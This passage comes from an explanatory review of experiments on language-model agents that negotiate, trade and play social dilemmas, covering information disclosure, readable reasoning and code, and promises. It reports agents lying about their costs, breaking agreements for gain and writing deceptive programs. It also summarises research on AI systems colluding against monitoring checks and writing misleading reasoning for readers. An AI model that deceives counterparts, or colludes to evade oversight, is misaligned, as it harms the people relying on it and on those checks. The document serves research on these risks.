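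The rules don't produce this balance. The game has no penalty for delay, so an opener could refuse everything until the fifth message and then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the two-message version. Most models settle before then. Grok 4.7 kept nearly all of the opener's advantage, and its sellers still took 98.7% of the surplus when they opened. GPT-5.1 was in between. Under full information, it made an offer at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded more than in its previous offer. Under coarse information, the counts were 5 and 2. Disclosure also affects which negotiations last that long, so these counts don't isolate a deadline effect, but they suggest that longer talks help only if the agents don't exploit the last offer.

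### Narrow and wide ranges of acceptable prices

Telling agents each other's exact limits helps most when few prices suit both sides. In one negotiation where each agent knew only its own limit, the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, each of which would have given the seller a profit. The seller replied each time that the price was below its cost, and asked for 45 and later 34. In its private notes, the buyer treated this false claim as evidence about the seller's cost, which it would have had no reason to do if it had known the cost. The seller turned down 26 on the last message, and both got nothing.

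When Erdogan and colleagues paired four models with one another, full disclosure raised the scores of all six pairings by 8 to 78 points on a 100-point scale where the surplus was 15 or less. Where the surplus was more than 35, full disclosure lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. When the limits are that far apart, agents are likely to find a workable price anyway, and each side has more to claim.

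Sharing private information may have reduced breakdowns partly by preventing mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money in 8 of 90 negotiations under least information and 5 of 90 under coarse information, but never under full information. The software blocked these deals, so they count as breakdowns. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model had written in its reasoning that it should reject the offer.

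### Trades that can be large or small

In the second market, the total surplus depends on what the agents exchange, whereas any deal over a single item creates the whole surplus. Each agent has plenty of one resource and a single unit of another, and prefers the resource the other agent has plenty of. Both can see who owns what. Coarse information adds the order of the other agent's preferences, and full information adds the exact value of each unit. The agents have eight messages, and each model plays 90 such markets at each level of information.

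An example with values from the study shows how exact numbers can reduce the total. Agent A has three units of copper and one of tin, and values copper at 45 a unit and tin at 55. Agent B has one unit of copper and three of tin, and values copper at 95 a unit and tin at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gives 3 copper for 3 tin | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 1 copper for 3 tin | 120 | 80 | 200 |

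If A knows only that B prefers copper, proposing the second trade is risky, because a partner who valued copper at 55 and tin at 45 would lose 80 and refuse. Once A sees B's exact values, it knows that B will still profit, so it can ask for much more, though this reduces the total gain by a third. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total. In this example, the extractive trade splits the gain more evenly, so a smaller total does not always mean a less fair result.

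Full disclosure made such counteroffers more common for several models. In markets where B had more to gain from them, GPT-6 Sol's counteroffers rose from 0.63 per negotiation under coarse information to 1.50 under full information. B's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5. But full disclosure helped the weaker traders, improving both agents' results in every group of markets for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3.

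Whether disclosure helps seems to depend on how much a model still has to learn. With only preference rankings, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already realized about 97% of the possible gains, so they could hardly improve their proposals by learning exact values and mainly learned how much they could demand. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 started at around 70% and had a lot to learn. The effect can also reverse within one model when the task gets harder. With ten kinds of resource instead of two, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's result from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum, and it improved the result for nine of the ten models.

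Conversation can partly replace disclosure. Extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's result by 31 points when the agents were first told only their own values, but by only 3 points under full information. This test covered only six markets, and B had the greater opportunity to extract in all of them.

### Auctions where disclosure destroyed trades

The third market has three buyers and three sellers, each with one unit to trade. In a single round, all six name a price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Under coarse information, everyone sees how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost. Under full information, everyone also sees the actual values and costs.

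Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's number, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller might ask 50, and they trade at 65. If both numbers are revealed, the buyer may bid only 55, knowing the seller would still profit, and the seller may ask 75, knowing the buyer would still gain. Each offer is reasonable on its own, but the bid is now below the ask, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 50 in total. The agents know which prices are possible, but not which one the other will name.

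This is largely what happened. Under full disclosure, sellers run by every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the models bid further below their values. The total gain fell for all ten models except Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The order of the bids and asking prices would still have matched the right buyers and sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. Almost all the losses came from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

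The next table shows how much the direction of the change varies between models and markets. The trade and auction columns give the share of the maximum gain under coarse and then full information, and the bargaining column gives the score at six messages. Entries are marked "higher" or "lower" where Erdogan and colleagues report only the direction of the change.

| | Trade with two resources | Bargaining over a price | Auction |
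| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | lower |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% → 79.0% | higher | lower |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | higher | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | lower | higher | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | lower | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most striking case. When its copies could talk, they used the numbers to find balanced prices, but when they had to name a single price without talking, the same kind of information made them lose almost a third of the total. Having a second chance to agree probably matters here. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models trade under the same midpoint rule, but with one buyer, one seller, messages and up to six rounds, so a pair whose demands were incompatible in one round could still agree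 in the next. Between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, whether both sides, one side or neither knew the other's limit.

The auction results also held when different models traded with each other. All six pairings of four models did worse with full than with coarse information, by 5 to 15 points, including the pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from full information when it traded only with copies of itself. The main weakness of the data is that each model answered each market only once per condition, so the confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not how much a model's answers would vary if it were asked again.

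### Giving the numbers to a mediator

In a separate arm of the resource-trading experiment, Erdogan and colleagues gave both agents' private information to a third copy of the model instead of to the agents themselves, so neither agent could exploit the other's numbers. They instructed this mediator to maximize the total gain. It proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

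Across the four models in this test, a mediator with exact values came close to the maximum total. When the agents negotiated directly on the same 30 markets, they did better with coarse information than with full information. A mediator with only rankings or no information did worse than the agents negotiating directly, because the agents could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had to guess. The mediated version also changed the goal, the prompt and the number of proposals, so the comparison doesn't show that giving the information to a mediator instead of the agents made the difference.

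A mediator that maximizes the total gain has no reason to consider how it is split. In the copper and tin example, it would propose three for three, which gives B nine tenths of the gain. A would accept, because 30 is better than nothing. Whether owners would keep using such a mediator depends on how often they are in A's position.

### Sharing a pool of resources

In the game that Yao and colleagues designed, the need for a joint plan is a bigger obstacle than a hidden price. Two agents buy from a shared pool of, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has three private projects that turn certain combinations of these resources into points. Each can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool contains, both score zero for that round. A game lasts four rounds.

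The researchers varied how far the projects conflict. In the mildest version, both agents can reach their individual maximum, and in the harshest, the best joint result is about half the sum of the two maxima. They ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination. The agents claimed too much in 15.7% of rounds overall, from 6.9% where the projects were compatible to 24.7% where they conflicted most.

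Two baselines help locate the problem. For the first, Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that each model had solved alone before the games, on its first attempt, with both agents' projects in view. One success doesn't prove that a model would succeed every time, but it shows that the puzzles weren't too hard. The second baseline removed the conversation. The table shows pairs' average points as a share of the best joint result.

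| Conflict between the projects | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Non-binding communication therefore made a large difference even when the agents had no conflict of interest, because there were several good plans and the agents had to choose the same one.

The remaining failures were of four types. Pairs did badly when they had no shared history, and resetting one agent's memory each round reduced the share of optimal rounds by 6 to 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and Qwen, though not for Sonnet. Pairs also stuck to early plans, repeating the same purchases after 29% of rounds that were valid but not optimal. In 6% of rounds, they split a resource equally when an unequal split would have earned more. Finally, they broke agreements. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label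 the transcripts, and it identified a broken commitment in 17% of all rounds and in 42% of those where the agents claimed too much.

It can be hard to tell why an agent broke an agreement. In one game, an agent could earn 9 points from 1 stone and 5 wood, while its partner could earn 9 from 5 stone and 1 wood. The agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave the rest. The partner agreed and bought the rest. The agent then bought 10 wood, which would have let it run its project twice for 18 points. Both scored zero because they had claimed 12 wood from a pool of 10. In its notes just before the purchase, the agent mentioned the stone that the partner would take "as discussed", but not its own limit on wood. Yao and colleagues classify this as forgetting. In another game, Qwen offered to take 6 stone and Sonnet agreed to take 4, but Qwen then announced that it would take all 10 because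 that would earn it 27 points. That looks much more like a broken promise than forgetting, and the researchers leave separating the two to future work.

### What full transparency repaired

Yao and colleagues tested how much private information contributed to the breakdowns by running 120 more games with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which each agent's prompt included both agents' projects.

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
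| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds where the agents claimed too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Points earned, as a share of the best joint result | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with a wasteful equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor but valid plans that the agents repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds where the agents misunderstood each other's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
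| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Telling agents each other's private information eliminated the misunderstandings and cut breakdowns by a third, from about 59 void rounds in 480 to 39. Most of the increase in points came from this drop, since in the rounds that counted, pairs earned about 91% of the best joint result without the information and 93% with it. The share of optimal rounds did not improve. The agents agreed on a decent plan early and then repeated it, even when a better one was available.

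Transparency hardly changed how often agents broke agreements, which suggests that broken agreements have a different cause. An agent that knows what its partner needs can still forget what it promised, or break the promise to score 18 points instead of 9. Transparency helped most when agents kept the same partner. In the games with the strongest conflict, void rounds fell from 11.2% to 3.8% for stable pairs, but only from 22.5% to 18.8% when one agent's memory was reset each round.

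Yao and colleagues picked this pairing as a hard test, calling it the weakest of their mixed pairs under strong conflict. But in their results, Qwen with Sonnet did worse, earning 63.8% of the best joint result compared with 74.0% for this pairing. They also measured joint points rather than each agent's share, so we can't tell whether transparency changed how the agents split the points.

A simpler remedy is to have the agents disclose their projects themselves. With Qwen and Sonnet under strong conflict, an instruction to begin each round by sharing project details reduced void rounds from 28.7% to 17.5% and raised the optimal rate from 20.7% to 28.8%. A second prompt told the agents to reason about each other's goals, and the optimal rate fell to 16.3%. Yao and colleagues suspect that this prompt made the agents overthink. But each prompt was tested in only 20 games, or 80 rounds, so the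 decline amounts to three or four rounds and could easily be chance. Telling agents to share project details still looked more useful than telling them to reason about each other's goals.

### Information that agents don't use, or shouldn't volunteer

A disclosed fact can only shift the split if an agent knows how to exploit it, and many models do this poorly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the side that did not know the other's limit got more of the surplus. Buyers took 58% to 70% when only the seller knew both limits, and sellers took 62% to 68% when only the buyer did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious demand and the informed side moved toward it. Both sides made offers in every round of this experiment, so neither had the power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which had made exact numbers so valuable to GPT-5.1.

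Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, color and warranty. They gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities. Agents understood the lists and often named the other side's priorities correctly in their reasoning before the halfway point. But an informed seller tended to grant what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. The next table gives the results for 100 negotiations per condition, on a scale where 0 is each side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

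| Who knew the other's priorities | No deal | Buyer's result per deal | Seller's result per deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 13% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Buyer only | 12% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Seller only | 22% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both | 14% | 0.73 | 0.42 |

With breakdowns counted as zero, informing only the seller reduced the seller's result from 0.39 to 0.31 and left the buyer's almost unchanged. Breakdowns rose from 13% to 22%, but this increase may not be real. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the condition in which neither side was informed, as part of another test, only 5% of negotiations failed, so two runs of the same setup differed by almost as much as the supposed effect. The other test required agents to write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. This step did not bring the deals closer to an efficient result, and among informed agents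 the failure rate was 20% with it and 13% without it.

Disclosure may seem safer than it is because today's models use the information badly. An agent that learned to base its demands on its partner's priorities would get more out of the same list, and the partner would end up worse off.

For the same reason, an agent that protects its owner should hesitate to reveal anything unasked. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures the effect of doing so. Its agents negotiate for a user against a program that follows fixed rules, so a scenario can be replayed with one added sentence that gives away private information. Where both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already revealed the information, adding the sentence reduced the agent's share by about 0.3 of the normalized surplus. Over all the paired runs, the deal rate also fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. These figures depend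 on how the program reacts to a disclosure, and another counterpart might respond more generously. But they show why the experiments on full information had to put both sides' numbers into the prompts, since an agent has little reason to disclose first if it expects the other side to keep quiet and use whatever it hears.

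## Does letting agents read each other's reasoning or code help?

An agent that doesn't reveal its limits in its messages often states them in the reasoning it writes before each move. A counterpart that could read this reasoning would learn what the agent wants and plans to do, without either agent having to disclose first. The term "visible reasoning" covers only cases in which the counterpart reads the reasoning. It doesn't cover whether reasoning before acting changes how agents bargain, or what researchers can learn by reading the reasoning afterwards.

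### Reasoning before acting

In a public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 and either keeps it or puts it into a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100, so each does better by keeping the money. But each ends up with 200 if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o make this choice in 100 single-round trials per condition. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60% when it first reasoned through five or six steps, and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

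GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Part of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than from reasoning itself. Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-shot games.

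| Without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Claude is the only model that played with its reasoning off and on, and its cooperation fell by just four and six points. The other rows compare different models, which may differ in more than their reasoning.

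Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own money and collected its share of what GPT-4o contributed.

These are old models, and newer ones defect even without reasoning. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four one-shot social dilemmas and told each to maximize its own points. The newer models defected almost every time, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both with reasoning and when told to answer without it. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though this fell to about a fifth in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. But Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that answered with no written reasoning,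 so the finding that newer models defect without reasoning rests on one model. The instruction to maximize points also matters, because an agent that cares only about its own points should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports exceptions. With reasoning switched off, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated at least 99.5% of the time in the public goods game, however many past rounds it was given. In some of the study's other games, results without reasoning varied widely from run to run.

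Switching off reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to get cooperation, and it would probably cause other failures. In the supply negotiations described earlier, most of the loss-making contracts came from the two models that did not reason step by step.

### Reasoning that only the experimenter reads

Most negotiation experiments keep the agents' reasoning private. A prompt reproduced in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) tells each agent that the other parties do not see its scratchpad. Researchers read the scratchpads to learn why talks failed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analyzes 8,807 private thoughts to separate deliberate withholding from misunderstanding. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents that could exchange messages wrote less about the payoff from a single round and more about reassuring the other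 side and following through.

This is evidence about what causes breakdowns, and it is sometimes weak, because an agent's stated reasons may not match what drives its behavior. It can't show whether visible reasoning prevents breakdowns, because the other agent never sees the reasoning.

### Reasoning that the counterpart reads

No experiment seems to have compared bargaining failure between agents that can read each other's reasoning and agents that cannot.

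Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether reading each other's reasoning helps agents, in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They paired 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) in every combination to play a set of games. In one game, Divide a Dollar, each player asks for part of a dollar, and both get nothing if the requests add up to more than a dollar. After each of five rounds, each player saw the other's request and the reasoning behind it.

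Reading another agent's reasoning could help by showing why it made a demand. Suppose one player asks for 60 cents because it expects the other to ask for 40, but the other asks for 50. From the demands alone, the second player can't tell whether the first is stubborn or guessed wrong. If the first player's reasoning shows that it would have settled for 50, the two can agree in the next round.

But every pair saw the reasoning, so the experiment had no comparison group. Potter and colleagues were studying whether models with similar internal representations of text cooperate better. They found that earnings in Divide a Dollar were 14% to 30% higher at the top of their similarity scale than at the bottom, depending on the texts they used to measure similarity. Their players also read the reasoning only after each round, whereas agents in a one-off negotiation would have to be able to read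 it before the deal closed.

### Programs that cooperate only with cooperators

Researchers have done more with code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the two programs then choose the moves. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

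| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without access to code, each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players can avoid this outcome by submitting programs that read each other's code. His program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. This pair of programs is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by replacing its own program.

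Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because renaming one variable would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a sturdier program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches every proof up to a set length and cooperates if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate too, and the proof system proves only true statements.

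DUPOC cooperates with its own copy, provided the length limit is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which looks like an endless loop, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves it. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". If a short enough proof of it exists, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both copies find the proof and cooperate.

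CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same logic, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC, because a proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they must make opposite moves, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because it does so only if it can prove that its opponent will too. Even a reader with the complete code could easily guess these outcomes wrong.

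### What language models do with readable code

DUPOC relies on proofs, while a language model reads code and judges what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this judgment on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. It still got 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model that could answer with or without it, raising GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the original code from 49% to 80%.

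Even the best model misjudged one program in eight, and the test covers only the easiest opponent, one that never defects. A program that forgives a defection and one that retaliates forever can both cooperate with that opponent for ten rounds, although the difference between them matters a great deal in bargaining.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. In each of a run's ten stages, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played a ten-round game in which each could read the other's code. Before writing its next program, an agent could study its opponent's last one and the results so far. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. In the Coin Game, a player gains a point for taking a coin of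 its own color and loses two when the other player takes a coin of that color.

Each agent was told to maximize its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so and deceive where that helped. GPT-4o classified the programs they wrote. Agents told not to deceive or exploit mostly wrote defenses against their opponent's last program and sometimes copied its logic. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write many feints, which are programs meant mainly to mislead the other side. Agents told only to maximize their score mixed defense and exploitation. One agent told to deceive wrote a Coin Game program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

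The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, so readable code did not guarantee that the cooperative type would last.

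The readable code may not have caused the cooperation that did occur. The experiment compared different instructions but did not compare visible code with hidden code. Each game also lasted ten rounds, which gives players a reason to cooperate even if they can't read each other's code, because an opponent can punish a defection in the next round. The agents seem to have relied on this. Their programs analyzed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

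*GENSTRAT* (2026) compares visible with hidden code. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 games, and other models played against these programs on identical deals, with and without seeing the code. The models gained 0.72 chips a game from seeing the code. Because only one side had this advantage, the result shows that models can use an opponent's code for their own benefit, but not that two agents who read each other's code reach more agreements.

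### Partial transparency and collusion

Real agents will rarely have each other's full code. They may know only which company built the other agent or how it behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this uncertainty by giving each program probabilities about which program it faces. The players are eight simple programs rather than language models, and they include DUPOC, CUPOD and one that always defects.

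A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. If its threshold is 80%, for example, it cooperates when that probability is 85% and defects when it is 75%. Transparency runs from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly.

With a threshold of 80%, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When little is visible, a player can switch to a program that defects but still looks enough like a cooperator to earn 3. When more is visible, the switch makes the other program defect too, and the gain disappears. Programs with higher thresholds needed more transparency. Those with a threshold of 50%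 needed a transparency of at most 0.14, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

These exact cutoffs depend on an open mathematical question about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for their main results. If the other answer is correct, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no single cutoff exists. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

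Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger. Some safety methods have one AI system check or argue against another. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if both keep quiet, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on the check. Reducing bargaining failure between agents can therefore harm other people. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models too, though they have not tested any.

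### Demands that become believable

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out a large part of bargaining, which is settling on one of several possible agreements, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. Suppose Alice and Bob send programs to divide 100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Alice's program demands 80 whatever Bob's code is. If she only announced this, Bob might not believe her and might ask for 50. If he can read her code before he writes his own, he knows that she won't back down, and his best reply is to ask for 20.

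Readable code thus makes stubbornness as believable as cooperation. Alice could submit a variant of DUPOC that makes a deal only with programs it can prove will accept 20. If Bob submitted such a program, bargaining would not break down, but he would get only a fifth of the total.

If both agents try this before reading each other's programs, their demands add up to 160 and they get nothing, like the two scheduling assistants in the first section. Reading first is also risky because, as DiGiovanni points out, a program can demand more from an agent that has read it.

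How much harm a clash between programs does depends largely on whether the parties can revise them afterwards. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could revise theirs nine times, so a clash in one stage did them little harm. Agents negotiating a single contract might not be able to revise theirs at all. Players don't divide a surplus in either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, so the experiments with code can't show how often readable programs would clash over the split, or whose demand would prevail.

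Readable reasoning might do less to support such demands, since an agent that writes "I will insist on 80" can still accept less. But it would also reveal the agent's limits, and disclosing limits has led some models to make much more lopsided deals.

### Writing for the reader

A program does what its code specifies, even if the code is hard to understand, but an agent doesn't have to act on the reasoning it writes. An agent that knows its counterpart is reading also has a motive to write whatever helps it in the negotiation, even if it's false. A seller whose cost is 400 could write in its reasoning that it can't go below 450, much as Claude Sonnet 5 misstated its cost in its messages to a buyer. If agents did this in their reasoning too, visible reasoning would be another channel for cheap talk.

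Duclaux and colleagues define an undetectable deviation as a change in what a player's program will do that doesn't change anything the other side observes. They prove that if both players can always make such a change, the information is useless and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, a program that the other side has observed only on a set of test cases can behave well on those and differently everywhere else. An agent that can write a cooperative plan and then defect seems to be in much the same position, at least in a one-off deal. In a longer relationship, its partner can compare its plans with its moves and stop believing the plans.

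The feints in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment are the closest evidence of agents writing with a reader in mind. They were common only among agents told to deceive, which suggests that Kimi-K2 did not often write misleading code when simply told to score well. The deception also gained little. But deception could be more common and more successful in reasoning, which doesn't have to run and score points as code does.

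Honest reasoning can be uninformative too. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), one model behaved noticeably differently from other models when deciding whether to give a particular counterpart preferred tasks, but its written reasoning did not clearly link this difference to the relevant fact about the counterpart. A partner reading that reasoning would have had trouble predicting the model's behavior.

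An experiment with three groups could separately measure how much reading an agent's reasoning helps and how much agents change what they write when they know it will be read. In the first group, reasoning would stay private. In the second, partners would read each agent's reasoning without the agent knowing. If fewer talks failed in the second group than in the first, the information itself helped. In the third, the agents would know that their partners were reading. If the benefit shrank, the agents had probably changed what they wrote. The third group matters most for practical use, because owners would soon find out that others were reading their agents' reasoning.

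## Do promises and precommitment prompts hold?

Nothing forces an agent to follow the plan in its written reasoning or to keep most of its promises to other agents. Suppose the buyer of the machine has to pay before the seller's agent ships it. The seller could use a precommitment prompt, which instructs her agent to ship whenever the buyer pays. The agent could promise the buyer that it will ship, which is cheap talk. Or both agents could sign a contract that no court or program will enforce, which is a public commitment without enforcement.

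The buyer usually can't see the seller's prompt, so an instruction in it reassures him only if he learns about it and believes the model will follow it. He can read the seller's message, but a dishonest seller would send the same one. A signed contract makes a breach easy to recognize, but that helps little unless the two will trade again or others are watching.

### Messages in a game of surprise attack

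*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* tests cheap talk in a game where each side has a reason to strike first. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends if either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving points. From best to worst, they are attacking while the other agent does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other agent attacks. A game lasts at most ten periods, but the agents are told only that the number is unknown.

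Each of three treatments makes one change to this baseline: adding a third agent, telling the agents that there are exactly ten periods, or letting them post non-binding public messages. Four models each played 20 games against copies of themselves in the baseline and in each treatment, for 320 games in total. The table shows how many ended in an attack. The rates for individual models follow from the pooled figures in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*.

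| | Baseline | Three agents | Known final period | Public messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing the final period had the largest effect, although every game had the same ten-period limit whether or not the agents knew it. In period 10, an agent has no future peace to protect, so it should attack. If both agents expect this, they have no future peace to protect in period 9 either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to period 1. Consistent with this reasoning, 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in period 1. No treatment combined messages with a known end, so the study can't show whether promises would hold under that condition.

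With three agents, each has to trust two others. Of the 65 attacks in that treatment, 51 involved more than one attacker and 33 involved all three.

Messages reduced simultaneous attacks from 27 of 80 games to 7, but one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27. About as many agents therefore suffered the worst outcome, being attacked while peaceful, with messages as without them. Only a simultaneous attack is clearly a bargaining failure, because both agents prefer mutual restraint to it. In a one-sided attack, the attacker gets its favorite outcome, at least for that period.

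The improvement also probably did not come from promises. Agents could read each other's messages only from the following period, but 33 of the 34 attacks in the message treatment and 51 of the 52 in the baseline came in period 1. The drop from 51 to 33 must therefore have some cause other than reading promises, perhaps that agents expected more cooperation once they knew a public channel existed. After period 1, only one game in each condition ended in an attack, so there were almost no later attacks for the messages to prevent.

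The models' private reasoning changed along with their behavior. The study sorted each private reasoning entry by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 50.8% of entries argued for cooperating because the game might go on for a long time, and 27.9% argued for attacking as a precaution. Entries about trust and signaling rose from 5.1% in the baseline to 14.0% with messages. In period 2, for instance, GPT-5 Mini wrote that it was showing restraint because its partner had signaled cooperation and repeating its own message would sustain that cooperation. A known final period raised the share of entries using backward induction from 1.2% to 27.3%.

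Peaceful games weigh more heavily in these percentages because they produce more entries. Two agents that keep the peace for ten periods write 20 entries, while a game that ends in period 1 yields two. Since more games stayed peaceful with messages, part of the rise in talk of trust may reflect more entries from agents that were already cooperating. In the public channel, 48.6% of GPT-5's messages argued openly for attacking, while 37.0% of Sonnet's spoke of trust and partnership.

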